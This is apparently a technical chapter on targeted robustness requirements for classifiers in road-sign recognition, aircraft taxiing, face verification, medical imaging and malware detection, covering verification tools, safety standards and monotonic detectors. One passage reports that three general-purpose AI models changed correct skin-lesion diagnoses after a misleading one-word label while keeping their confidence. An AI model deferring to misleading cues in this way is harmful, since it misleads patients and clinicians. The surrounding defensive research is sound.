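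Suppose green's lead over red can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, and the attacker can move the image by at most 0.5. The lead can then change by at most 2. If the network correctly classified the original image as red, green was behind, so it can lead by at most 2 on the altered image. A system that rejects every "green" with a lead over red of 2 or less will catch all such attacks.

This partly answers Cullen and colleagues. The check works without detecting whether someone has altered the image, as long as the original image was correctly classified and any change is within the stated distance. The check can also cover only the dangerous errors. If the only dangerous error is reading red as green, the system never has to refuse the answers "red" or "yellow".

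The method depends on a valid limit on how fast the lead can change. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had such a limit for one network designed to provide it, and their detector caught every successful attack within the stated distance. For standard networks, they estimate the limit near each image, and the estimate may be too low. On one such network for CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every attack tested, but only 62 to 82 per cent of these rejections had a formal guarantee.

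The detectors also refuse some unaltered images. At a distance of 0.5, one of them refused 93.6 per cent of unaltered images on a standard CIFAR-10 network. Training the network on adversarial examples reduced this to 32.2 per cent, and the detector still caught at least 99 per cent of the attacks. On a network for large photographs, with a distance of only 0.1, a detector caught every tested attack and refused 3.6 per cent of unaltered images.

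Whether a 3.6 per cent refusal rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a refusal. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest human review for uploaded pictures, a second check for people logging in, and a safe stop for cars. A reviewer may be able to handle 3.6 per cent of uploads. But a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would produce about one refusal every second, so the car would need to combine several pictures before deciding to stop. An attacker who only wants to block a road could also cause refusals on purpose, which is easier than getting red classified as green.

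## Road signs, traffic lights and aircraft

The harm from a misclassification depends on what the vehicle does next. To decide which misclassifications to forbid, designers can list the possible wrong classes for each sign, work out how the vehicle would react to each, and rate the harm.

### From a wrong answer to a forbidden pair

Wang and colleagues introduce their tool ViTaX with the example of a network that correctly recognises a stop sign. The nearest wrong class is "No Passing", which they consider low risk, but mistaking the sign for a "60 kph" speed limit would be dangerous. A verifier that looks for any wrong class would concentrate on "No Passing", so they direct ViTaX at "60 kph".

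These two errors differ less when judged by what the car would do. A car that reads the stop sign as "60 kph" drives through the junction and may speed up, while one that reads it as "No Passing" won't overtake but also drives through. Of the 43 classes in the German collection of traffic signs that Wang and colleagues use, only a few, such as "give way" and "no entry", would make a car slow down or stop. The set of dangerous target classes for the stop sign therefore contains almost every other class, and ruling out errors into that set is nearly as strict a requirement as local robustness. "No Passing" is a much milder error only if the car has another reason to stop, such as a junction marked on its map.

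Targeted requirements are more useful for speed limits. Suppose a country has eight of them: 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 km/h. They form 56 ordered pairs of true and predicted limits, and in half of these the prediction is too low, so the car only drives slowly. If the designers accept those errors, as well as readings up to 20 km/h too high, only 19 pairs remain forbidden. For example, the network may read a 60 as a 30, but not a 30 as a 60.

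### Rating the harm

Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, developers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (practically never) to E4 (in almost every drive). It describes how often the situation occurs, such as approaching a junction with a stop sign, and not how often the network makes an error there.
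- Controllability runs from C0 (easy for anyone to control) to C3 (hard or impossible to control). It covers other road users as well as the driver.

The three ratings together determine a safety level from A to D, with D the most demanding. When none of the ratings is zero, adding them gives the same level as the standard's table. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. The ratings in the table here are invented and assume a car with no driver ready to take over.

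| Error | What the car does | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop read as 60 km/h | Crosses the junction without stopping | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Stop read as No Passing | Crosses the junction without stopping | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| 30 read as 60 km/h near a school | Passes children at twice the limit | 3 | 3 | 3 | C |
| 60 km/h read as Stop | Brakes hard with a car close behind | 2 | 3 | 2 | A |
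| 60 read as 30 km/h | Drives slowly | 1 | 4 | 1 | None |

If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, the controllability rating of the first error might drop to 2 and its level to C. The designers could forbid every pair rated B or higher, which in this table means the first three.

These levels shouldn't be used directly as costs in a cost matrix, because they include exposure, or how often a situation arises, which the costs should leave out. Severity and controllability are closer to what the costs should measure. A level also determines how rigorous the development process must be, but it doesn't set a permitted error rate for a classifier.

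### What the vehicle standards require

ISO 26262 addresses faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. But a network can run exactly as designed and still read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Conference slides by Critical Systems Labs separate the question of whether developers have implemented a function correctly from the question of whether the function is safe enough as specified. Perception errors in a working network fall mainly under the second question, which ISO 21448 covers. Developers who follow ISO 21448 look for weaknesses in the function itself and for the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun behind a sign.

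ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this work to AI in series-production vehicles. Its final draft has clauses on classifying errors by their effect on safety, limiting wrong outputs, and choosing metrics and thresholds.

Hawkins (2025) works through a stop-sign example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. According to his summary, developers must justify their safety requirements and trace each one to its source, such as a wider safety requirement or a known weakness. They must also report any part of the input space where the system doesn't meet the requirements. None of the obligations he lists sets a robustness figure for a pair of classes, so developers have to derive their own from an analysis of the vehicle.

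Hawkins starts with the number of missed stop signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles of driving. He then takes into account how many stop signs the car will meet, how many pictures it takes of each, and how far away it must begin to brake. The result is three requirements:

1. The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct place, in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
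2. Where there is no stop sign, the network must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
3. Detected stop signs must be within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The first requirement counts every way of missing a stop sign equally, so reading it as "60 kph" is no worse than reading it as "give way". The second concerns errors into one class from every other source. It is also ambiguous. If it means that each frame must have a more than 99 per cent chance of containing no false stop sign, a camera taking 30 pictures a second could still produce a false detection about every three seconds. Hawkins expects the rest of the system to combine many frames before it acts.

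The 95 per cent figure has a similar weakness. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, or roughly 170 frames. Missing the sign in nine of these frames, scattered at random, would do no harm. But a network that detects 19 stop signs in every frame and misses the twentieth in all of them also reaches 95 per cent, provided each sign appears in the same number of frames. One car in twenty would then drive through the stop sign. The permitted error per sign therefore has to be stated separately from the permitted error per frame.

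These requirements describe performance on the pictures a car normally takes, and none mentions a perturbation region. A designer could add a targeted requirement, such as "For at least 99 per cent of stop signs in the test set, a verifier proves that no change within the stated region makes the network read the sign as a speed limit." The first requirement would still be needed, because a network that reads every stop sign as "No Passing" would meet the new one.

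### How ViTaX searches for a proof

ViTaX takes a picture of class y, a target t chosen by the user, and a limit ε on how much each pixel may change. It looks for a group of pixels that can all change by up to ε, in any direction and at the same time, without closing the gap between the two classes' score ranges. The search has three steps:

1. It calculates how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would affect t's score, and ranks the pixels from the most to the least influential.
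2. It lets the first few pixels in the ranking vary and keeps the others fixed. A verifier calculates the range of scores that the network can produce, a process called reachability analysis, and checks that y's lowest score is above t's highest.
3. It lengthens the list after a successful proof and shortens it after a failure, until it finds the longest list that passes.

In Wang and colleagues' example, a picture has 16 pixels. The proof fails for all 16 and for the first 8, succeeds for the first 4, fails for the first 6 and succeeds for the first 5, so the result is the first 5 pixels.

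This procedure is a binary search, which discards about half of the remaining lengths after each check. It works because letting more pixels vary can only add to the outputs the network can reach, so if an exact check fails for 6 pixels, it also fails for 7 or more. A picture with 784 pixels needs about ten checks.

The ranking uses only t's score, although the proof also depends on y's. A pixel therefore ranks low if changing it greatly lowers the score for "Stop" but hardly affects the score for "60 kph", even though that change would narrow the gap between the two. The proof remains valid for whatever pixels are on the list, but another ranking could produce a longer or shorter list.

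### Results on traffic signs

For the German signs, Wang and colleagues used a small network with one convolutional layer of eight 3 × 3 filters and one fully connected layer. It took colour pictures of 28 × 28 pixels and classified 85.35 per cent of unaltered signs correctly. The main tests used 100 correctly classified pictures. The appendix gives the permitted change as 25/255, about a tenth of the brightness range.

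The next table compares ViTaX with VeriX, an earlier tool that checks against all wrong classes. The set sizes seem to be pixel counts, since no method in the paper has a set size above 784.

| | ViTaX | VeriX |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the pixel set | 30.57 | 764.97 |
| Time per picture (seconds) | 47.23 | 1,536.34 |
| Fidelity | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Target avoided when other pixels change | 70% | 93% |

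Wang and colleagues prefer a smaller set of pixels because it gives a more focused explanation, but a larger set is better for safety because the guarantee then covers changes to more pixels. They note that a robust network produces a large set and that an empty set is a warning. On average, ViTaX could guarantee only that changing about 31 of the 784 pixels would not produce the target class.

The two set sizes also measure opposite things, because ViTaX lists the pixels that may change, whereas VeriX lists the ones that must stay fixed to guarantee the answer. An average VeriX set of 765 pixels leaves only about 19 free to change. ViTaX therefore allows changes to 31 influential pixels while ruling out one wrong class, and VeriX allows changes to about 19 while ruling out every wrong class. The difference between 31 and 19 is much smaller than the one between 31 and 765.

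Fidelity measures how far the worst permitted change to the selected pixels raises the target's score, compared with the source's original score. It subtracts a penalty if other wrong classes rise above the target. High fidelity shows that ViTaX picked pixels relevant to the chosen error, but not that the network is safe from it.

For the last row of the table, Wang and colleagues kept the selected pixels fixed and replaced others with parts of pictures from the target class, 500 times per picture. With ViTaX's pixels fixed, the classifier's answer became the target class in 30 per cent of the trials. The replacements changed the pictures by far more than ε, so the results don't contradict the proofs, but they show how much the answer can depend on pixels outside the selected set.

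ViTaX was about 33 times faster than VeriX, mainly because VeriX checks pixels one at a time. But a complete safety check of a stop sign with eight forbidden speed limits would need eight runs, or about six minutes at the average time. The table gives only averages, so it doesn't show how well the network resists the change from "Stop" to "60 kph".

For a "straight ahead" sign with "turn right" as the target, ViTaX selected pixels beside the arrow's shaft, where the head of a right-turn arrow would be. In another test, the source was a 50 km/h limit and the target was the end of an 80 km/h limit. The verifier found that the selected set was not robust against a third class, "60", which a designer who checked only the target would have missed.

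### Direction matters here too

Wang and colleagues also measured how many pixels could change for each pair of handwritten digits. The average was about 45 pixels (5.8 per cent) for a 1 with 7 as the target, and about 131 (16.7 per cent) for a 7 with 1 as the target. The sets for a 1 were small for every target, which fits the finding by Papernot and colleagues that a 1 is easy to turn into other digits. But the size of a set depends on the ranking as well as the network, so it is only a rough measure of how hard the error is to cause.

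Larger networks took little extra time. Wang and colleagues tested five digit classifiers with between 10,738 and 693,802 parameters on ten images each, and the average time per image ranged from about 55 to 67 seconds. Raising the permitted change from 25/255 to 55/255 had almost no effect on the time, but for the largest network it reduced the set from about 421 pixels to 91.

These results come from a verification method called CP-Star, which may give a weaker guarantee than the word "formal" suggests. Wang and colleagues cite a source for CP-Star with "Probabilistic Robustness Analysis" in its title, so the method's results probably hold with a stated confidence rather than with certainty. Their other main method, Approx-Star, encloses every possible output, and its results are certain apart from rounding and program errors. They used both methods and don't say which one produced the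 traffic-sign results.

### Changes outside the selected pixels

The proof covers only changes of up to ε to the pixels that ViTaX selected. "Targeted" describes how ViTaX chose those pixels, since the verifier allows every combination of such changes, including ones that don't favour the target. If the set has 31 pixels, the other 753 must keep their original values. The proof therefore doesn't cover a shadow that slightly darkens the whole sign, or a sticker that covers other pixels or changes a selected pixel by more than ε.

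A designer who needs a guarantee for the whole picture should therefore first check all the pixels at once. If condition (c) holds for the whole region, no search is needed. If the check fails, ViTaX can show which small group of pixels is enough to make the proof fail, though the cause may still be a weakness in the verifier rather than in the network.

Weather needs another kind of region, because it changes all the pixels together. Paterson, Wu and colleagues, in *DeepCert*, verify image classifiers against blur, haze and changes in contrast. For example, a designer could model haze by mixing a picture with a uniform grey:

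hazy picture = (1 − h) × original + h × grey

Here h is the amount of haze, from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 28 × 28 pixels contains 2,352 values, all of which now depend on h. The region is a straight line between the original picture and plain grey, so a verifier can search it much more easily than a region where every value varies separately. The verifier could then calculate how much haze a picture of a stop sign can contain before the classifier scores any speed limit higher than "stop".

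At full haze, every sign looks the same, so no network can tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign. The designer therefore has to set a maximum amount of haze, and the car needs another way to stay safe when the haze exceeds it.

### Steering an aircraft on the ground

The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Gopinath and colleagues tested give one of five pieces of advice, so a forbidden error can be advising "strong left" when the correct advice is "strong right". TaxiNet, a vision network for steering an aircraft along the ground, outputs a number instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers.

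Wang and colleagues used ViTaX on a small version of this network. The small version takes a greyscale image of 27 × 54 pixels, passes it through 20 ReLU units and returns one value, which they describe as a steering angle. In their five example images, the predictions are within 0.15 of the correct value. For a small shift in the steering angle, ViTaX selected mainly the white lines near the centre of the image, and for larger shifts, features further ahead. They don't give a run time or perturbation size for this task, so the examples show only that the method can run on such a network.

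When a network has a single output, a designer can forbid a range of values instead of comparing two scores. In one example, the correct steering value is 5.06 and the network predicts 5.13. Any value below 0 would turn the aircraft the other way, so the designer could require the lowest reachable output to stay above 0. In another example, the correct value is −1.21 and the network predicts −1.16, so the highest reachable output must stay below 0. Shifting the output by 2 could violate the second requirement but not the first.

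The forbidden range should depend on the aircraft's position. Turning slightly left may be harmless in the middle of a taxiway but dangerous at its left edge, and a fixed limit on the steering error would treat both cases the same.

### Several frames and one remembered sign

Proofs about a classifier usually concern one picture, but a car takes many pictures of each sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) measures physical attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems and reports that these systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car passes it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it.

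Suppose there are 20 such moments and an attack has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each. If the results are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. But neighbouring frames look much alike, so a sticker that works in one will often work in the next, and the real chance could be anywhere between 12 and 90 per cent. Attack results on single pictures can therefore greatly overstate the danger to a complete system.

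Memory probably has the opposite effect on a false sign. If the system remembers a sign after one detection, an attacker needs to succeed only once. If the attack has a 1 per cent chance of success at each of 20 independent moments, the system will detect the false sign in about 18 per cent of drives past it.

To make the car treat a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit, the attacker may have to prevent every correct detection and also cause at least one false one. To prove that the system will store the stop sign, it is enough to show that it is certain to detect the sign at one moment, but proving that it will never store "60 kph" requires condition (a) to hold at every moment. If the system stores both signs, the outcome depends on which one it obeys.

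How early the car recognises the sign also matters. A car braking gently from 50 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop. If it first recognises the sign 10 metres away, it has to brake much harder and may still enter the junction. A correct classification in the last few frames doesn't make up for earlier errors, so a test should count only the frames in which the car still has time to act.

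A proof about the classifier also leaves out an earlier step. In the system Hawkins describes, one stage draws a box around each object and the next labels what is inside it. If an attacker prevents the first stage from drawing a box around a sign, the classifier never receives the sign, so no proof about its answers can protect against this attack.

### Maps and other sensors

Hawkins also suggests combining the camera's reading with the car's GPS position. An invented example shows how much this can change the decision. Suppose a network reads a stop sign as "60 kph" once in 1,000 times, and reads a 60 km/h sign correctly 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 2 per cent of all signs are stop signs and 10 per cent are 60 km/h signs. Without a map, and considering only these two kinds of sign, the chance that a sign read as "60 kph" is really a stop sign is about 0.02 per cent.

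Now suppose the map gives a 95 per cent chance of a stop sign at this place and a 1 per cent chance of a 60 km/h limit. The calculation becomes

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 9.1%

If wrongly driving on is 20 times as bad as wrongly stopping, as in the traffic-light example, the car should stop whenever this chance exceeds about 4.8 per cent. The map therefore changes the better action from driving on to stopping, although the camera's output was the same in both cases.

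A map reduces the average harm from a wrong label only where the map is correct. Temporary signs at roadworks may not be on it, and the people working there depend on drivers obeying them. A designer might therefore relax the robustness requirement for permanent stop signs but keep it for temporary ones. Radar can detect a crossing car, but it can't read the sign.

Memory and maps help less with traffic lights than with road signs. The system can safely keep a detected stop sign in memory until the car has passed, because the sign never changes, but a light that was green two seconds ago may now be red. The system can compare a few recent frames, but it has to discard old readings quickly. A map can show that a junction has traffic lights, but not which colour is lit. Reading red as green therefore remains a serious error even in a car with a good map.

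Researchers have found adversarial examples for traffic lights as well as signs. According to the University of Oxford, a tool called SafeCV automatically found altered photographs of Oxford traffic lights that misled a network. The university says the tool is fast enough to support real-time decisions, but that the size of real images is a major obstacle to proving that self-driving cars are safe. A designer would also have to separate the results by true and predicted colour, such as red mistaken for green.

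### Acting on answers without a proof

A car can also react differently to answers that pass a check and answers that fail it. Calinescu, who led the Safe-SCAD project at the University of York, describes one such method, DeepDECS. During development, verification methods measure how uncertain the network's answers are, and the vehicle's control software takes this uncertainty into account. During operation, another check estimates how trustworthy each answer is, and the software acts more cautiously on the less trustworthy ones.

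Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 0.5 per cent of the lights the network labels "green, trusted" are really red, and 8 per cent of those it labels "green, untrusted". With the earlier costs of 100 for driving through a red light and 5 for stopping at a green one, driving on after a trusted answer costs 0.5 on average and stopping costs about 5. After an untrusted answer, driving on costs 8 and stopping costs 4.6. The car should therefore drive on after a trusted answer and stop after an untrusted one.

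As with refusing suspicious inputs, the car needs this check only for the answer "green", since it stops for "red" anyway. The check also has to be fast. ViTaX took 47 seconds per sign on average, and in that time a camera taking 30 pictures a second would record about 1,400 more. ViTaX therefore suits analysis before a car goes on the road, which is the main use Wang and colleagues recommend. Checks that compare a score lead with a known limit, like Murray's, take milliseconds, but they may reject more answers than a slower proof would.

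Designers also have to test such a check on altered pictures, because the 0.5 per cent error rate measured on ordinary pictures would not apply under attack. A stable answer can still be wrong, as Cullen and colleagues warn about certificates.

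## Faces, voices, medical images and malware

Many more people would gain from a phone accepting the wrong face or a scanner passing a malicious file than from a car misreading a road sign. The attacker's aim therefore helps determine which error to forbid in face recognition and malware detection.

### Impersonation and evasion

A face verification system decides whether two pictures show the same person, such as a live picture and one a phone stored during setup. It usually turns each face into a list of numbers, measures the distance between the two lists, and accepts the match if the distance is at or below a threshold. Speaker verification, which some banks use for telephone customers, does much the same with voices.

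An attacker who attempts impersonation wants to be accepted as one chosen person, so success is a targeted error. An attacker who attempts evasion, also called dodging, wants any result other than being recognised as themselves. *FACESEC* (2021) illustrates impersonation with someone who wants to pass as a laptop's authorised user, and evasion with a terrorist who wants to get past a biometric check.

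For a stored picture of person B and an acceptance threshold T, the two requirements are:

- **No impersonation of B:** for every permitted change to a picture of someone else, the distance to B's stored picture stays above T.
- **No evasion by B:** for every permitted change to a picture of B, the distance to B's stored picture stays at or below T.

Each requirement compares one distance with a fixed threshold T, so it doesn't involve the scores of other classes. Lowering T makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

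Impersonation is generally harder than evasion, according to *RobFR* (2020), a set of robustness tests for face recognition. A defence proposed in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) was also weaker against evasion, probably because the attacker did not have to resemble a specific person. The *RobFR* tests also showed that highly accurate face recognition methods were not much more robust than less accurate ones.

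The same two requirements work for voices, but the permitted changes must differ. Background noise and a poor telephone line alter a whole recording, so a limit on the change to each audio sample describes them badly.

### False matches and false non-matches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from many companies. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) defines both as functions of the threshold, because a stricter threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second.

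A company could make either rate look good by moving the threshold, so a fair comparison fixes one rate and measures the other. ROC (2025), an American vendor, reports its NIST results on visa and border photographs as false non-match rates at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in the March 2026 NIST ranking, which also uses false non-match rates, ROC's newest algorithm had the fourth-lowest rate for pairs of police photographs and the fifth-lowest for pairs of border photographs.

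On a phone, a false match lets a stranger in, while a false non-match only makes the owner try again or type a passcode. The designer should therefore choose a strict threshold and guard against impersonation of the owner. The owner has no reason to evade the system.

With a watchlist, the attacker is often a person on the list who wants to avoid recognition. The security failure is then a false non-match, so the system has to meet the requirement against evasion. This calls for a looser threshold, which produces more false matches, and these harm people who have done nothing wrong. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. In one case, police held a woman who was eight months pregnant for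 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

A search also gives many chances for a false match. ROC describes a NIST search test with a database of 1.6 million people. If each comparison independently had a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, a search for someone who isn't in the database would return 1.6 false matches on average, and at least one about 80 per cent of the time. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the rate per comparison would have to be about 1 in 160 million.

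NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) gives search error rates that depend on both the number of people enrolled and the threshold. It also separates identification, which uses a threshold, from investigation, which doesn't. Without a threshold, the software can list the most similar faces even if the right person isn't in the database, and the investigator then has to recognise that none of them is correct.

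### What an average hides about one person

A false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000 is an average over many pairs of people. Suppose a system has 1,000 enrolled people. A random stranger has a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of falsely matching each of the first 999, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of falsely matching the last. The average is still almost exactly 1 in 1,000,000, but the stranger's chance of getting into the last person's account is about 500 times the average.

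Random pairs also include many people who look nothing alike, so their false match rate may not apply to an attacker, who can choose a victim who looks similar. If half the pairs were a man and a woman, and such pairs never matched, the rate for pairs of the same sex would be twice the average. For close relatives it could be far higher. NIST (2022) used photographs from Twins Days, a festival for twins, in one of its face recognition reports.

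Error rates can also differ between groups. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted customers, including an 11-year-old girl, because of false matches. Regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they noted higher false-positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

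Above all, the published rate describes unaltered pictures. An attack can be easy even when that rate is very low, as with the target rates estimated by random sampling. An attacker may also be satisfied with matching any enrolled person. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) describes "master faces", images that match many identities, and a more general attack in which a set of images must match everyone on one list and nobody on another.

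A per-target requirement would show how well each enrolled person is protected. For each person, the designer could report the share of other people's test pictures that a verifier proves will not match that person after any permitted change. The person with the lowest share most needs a stricter threshold or a second check, such as a passcode.

### Medical images: sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test correctly clears. Reading a malignant lesion as benign lowers sensitivity, while the reverse error lowers specificity.

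Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, explain that missing a melanoma delays diagnosis and lets the cancer reach a more advanced stage. Calling a harmless mole malignant can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, which usually does much less harm. They tested three general-purpose AI models on pictures of 26 melanomas and 26 benign moles. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each classified 30 of the 52 correctly, but Gemini missed 22 melanomas and raised no false alarms, while GPT-5.4 missed 16 and raised six. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 10 and raised nine. None of the three is a certified medical device.

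The best balance between sensitivity and specificity depends on what happens after the classifier gives its result. In an invented example, 10,000 people attend a screening programme and 100 of them have cancer.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 90% | 5 | 990 |
| High | 80% | 99% | 20 | 99 |

A screening programme may prefer the low threshold, because a false alarm leads to another test, while a missed cancer may remain hidden until the next appointment. But only 95 of the 1,085 people flagged at that threshold have cancer, about 9 per cent, so doctors can't operate based on this result. The confirmatory test needs high specificity, because a false positive there can lead to surgery.

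The errors to forbid also depend on the stage of diagnosis. In screening, a benign image altered to look malignant will probably lead to a second test, but a malignant image altered to look benign may get no further attention. The designer can therefore choose to forbid only the change from malignant to benign. At the confirmation stage, both errors may be serious enough to forbid.

A low threshold also makes the serious error harder to cause, because an attacker has to lower the malignancy score further. The cost-based rule had the same effect for traffic lights.

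### Robustness in each direction

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, measured errors in each direction separately. They trained a diagnostic network on mammograms and used two other networks to alter the test images, removing signs of cancer from some and adding them to others. The results cover only images that the diagnostic network had classified correctly before the change.

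| Original image | Correct before the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 44 of 74 | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| No cancer | 319 of 364 | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |

The overall figure of 69.1 per cent mostly reflects the images without cancer, which made up 319 of the 363. With equal numbers of each kind, it would have been about 80 per cent. The difference between the two kinds may come partly from the threshold of 0.5, at which the network already missed 30 of the 74 cancers. A lower threshold would probably have made the dangerous change succeed less often and the opposite change more often.

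Most robustness proofs cover small pixel changes, but Zhou and colleagues altered the tissue on which the diagnosis depends. A network that answers "no cancer" after the signs of cancer have been removed may be reading the altered image correctly, but it is wrong about the patient. A proof for small pixel changes would not prevent this error, and a hospital would also need to check that nobody had tampered with the file. Looking at the images isn't enough, since five breast radiologists recognised only between 29 and 71 per cent of the altered ones.

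Güler and colleagues also attached a misleading one-word diagnosis to each skin image. Every model changed every answer it had originally got right, in both directions. Each of the three models changed between 17 and 26 answers from benign to malignant, and between 4 and 16 from malignant to benign. These counts don't show that the first error is easier to cause, because the models had originally got more benign images right than malignant ones. Gemini, for example, had recognised only four melanomas. The models' stated confidence hardly fell, so a rule that refers uncertain cases to a doctor would not have caught these errors.

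A per-target requirement for a medical classifier could be that, for at least a stated share of the malignant test images it classifies correctly, no permitted change produces the answer "benign". The designer should report this share together with ordinary sensitivity. If a network recognises 60 per cent of cancers and a verifier proves this for 90 per cent of those, only 54 per cent of all cancers are protected.

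### Malware: scores that can only rise

Malware authors want their files to pass as harmless, so developers usually judge a detector by its detection rate (sensitivity) at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1 per cent.

Many malware detectors list a file's features, such as the functions it uses and the permissions it requests, and add up the evidence without running the file. Harmless-looking features lower the suspicion score, so an attacker can try to add enough of them to outweigh the malicious ones. More than twenty years ago, Lowd and Meek showed that spam could get past filters in the same way, by including "good words" from legitimate email (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, *More Is Never Less*, 2026).

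A monotonic classifier prevents this by never letting an added feature lower the score. If every feature of file x′ is at least as high as the same feature of file x, then

suspicion score of x′ ≥ suspicion score of x

Suppose a detector flags files that score at least 4, and a malicious file scores 5 because it has two suspicious features worth 3 and 2. If an ordinary detector subtracts 1 for each of two harmless features, the score falls to 3 and the file gets through. A monotonic detector can't subtract anything, so the score stays at 5 or rises.

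This guarantee holds for changes of any size, whereas most proofs in earlier sections cover only small ones. A flagged file can grow to a hundred times its size and the detector will still flag it. Like the feature-convex classifiers described earlier, a monotonic detector protects against errors in only one direction, so added content can still make a harmless file look malicious.

### Which features an attacker can lower

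The guarantee holds only if attackers can't lower the features' values. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) therefore examined each type of feature and dropped those that an attacker could easily change in either direction, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept about 100,000 of 200,000 features.

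They also rewrote some features so that an attacker could only raise them. An attacker can easily remove a trusted company's digital signature from a program but would find it hard to obtain one for malware, so their feature is 1 when the signature is missing and 0 when it is present. They also merged several features for different packers (tools that hide a program's contents) into a single feature for the use of any packer, so switching packers does not change its value.

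Incer and colleagues trained detectors on data from before each of five dates and tested them on data from after it. On average, the monotonic detector found 61.9 per cent of malware, with false alarms on 1.0 per cent of harmless files. An ordinary detector with all the features found 74.6 per cent, with false alarms on 0.9 per cent. The gap in detection ranged from about 8 to 20 percentage points across the dates. They call the average loss of about 13 points the cost of security, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from the monotonic rule and how much from dropping half the features.

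Combining the monotonic detector with an ordinary one can recover most of the loss. The combined detector flags a file if either one does, so any file the monotonic detector flags stays flagged. One such combination found about 73 per cent of malware with 1.1 per cent false alarms. The monotonic detector alone found 56 per cent, and attackers limited to the permitted changes can't hide any of those files, though they may be able to hide the other 17 per cent.

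Microsoft has used monotonic models alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus software since late 2018. It reports that the monotonic models detect less malware overall, but that one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught.

Microsoft also describes criminals who obtained trusted certificates by posing as legitimate businesses. This weakens the assumption that attackers can't get a trusted signature, although Incer and colleagues used only a short list of signers who had never signed malware in their data. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore certificates and all other signs that a file is clean, so a stolen or fraudulent certificate doesn't help the attacker.

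### Later attempts to reduce the loss

Other researchers applied the idea to different kinds of detector. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) built a neural network without negative weights and then tried relaxing the restriction. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) covers detectors that watch a running program. In these detectors, extra lines in the log can only raise the estimated probability of malware.

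Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, define a detector as robust if the permitted changes never turn its decision from malicious to benign. They argue that every such detector is equivalent to a monotonic one with suitably transformed features. In the simplest case, the only feature is the detector's own decision, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, and the permitted changes can change this feature only from 0 to 1. The score behind a malicious decision can still fall, as long as it stays above the threshold. The argument starts from a detector that is already robust, so it doesn't tell designers how to find an accurate one.

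They tested several Windows malware detectors with eight existing attacks. The first column of figures gives the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one. The second gives the share of 200 detected malware samples that the detector still flagged after every attack.

| Detector | Ranks a malicious file higher | Still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision trees, standard features | 97.5% | 75.0% |
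| Monotonic decision trees, standard features | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Monotonic decision trees, 40 features that are hard to lower | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest, the same 40 features | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The second row shows that a monotonic detector gives no protection when attackers can lower its features. The detector in the third row applies a monotonic rule to suitable features, which gives a guarantee but makes it much less accurate. The random forest did nearly as well against these attacks and was far more accurate, but it has no guarantee against new ones.

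Gimenez and colleagues propose ERDALT, which learns to combine features that attackers can change, producing new features that attackers can raise but not lower. For example, if an attacker replaces one function with an equivalent one, the combined count of both functions stays the same. ERDALT learns these combinations from examples of attacks, so it may fail against a kind of change that the examples don't include.

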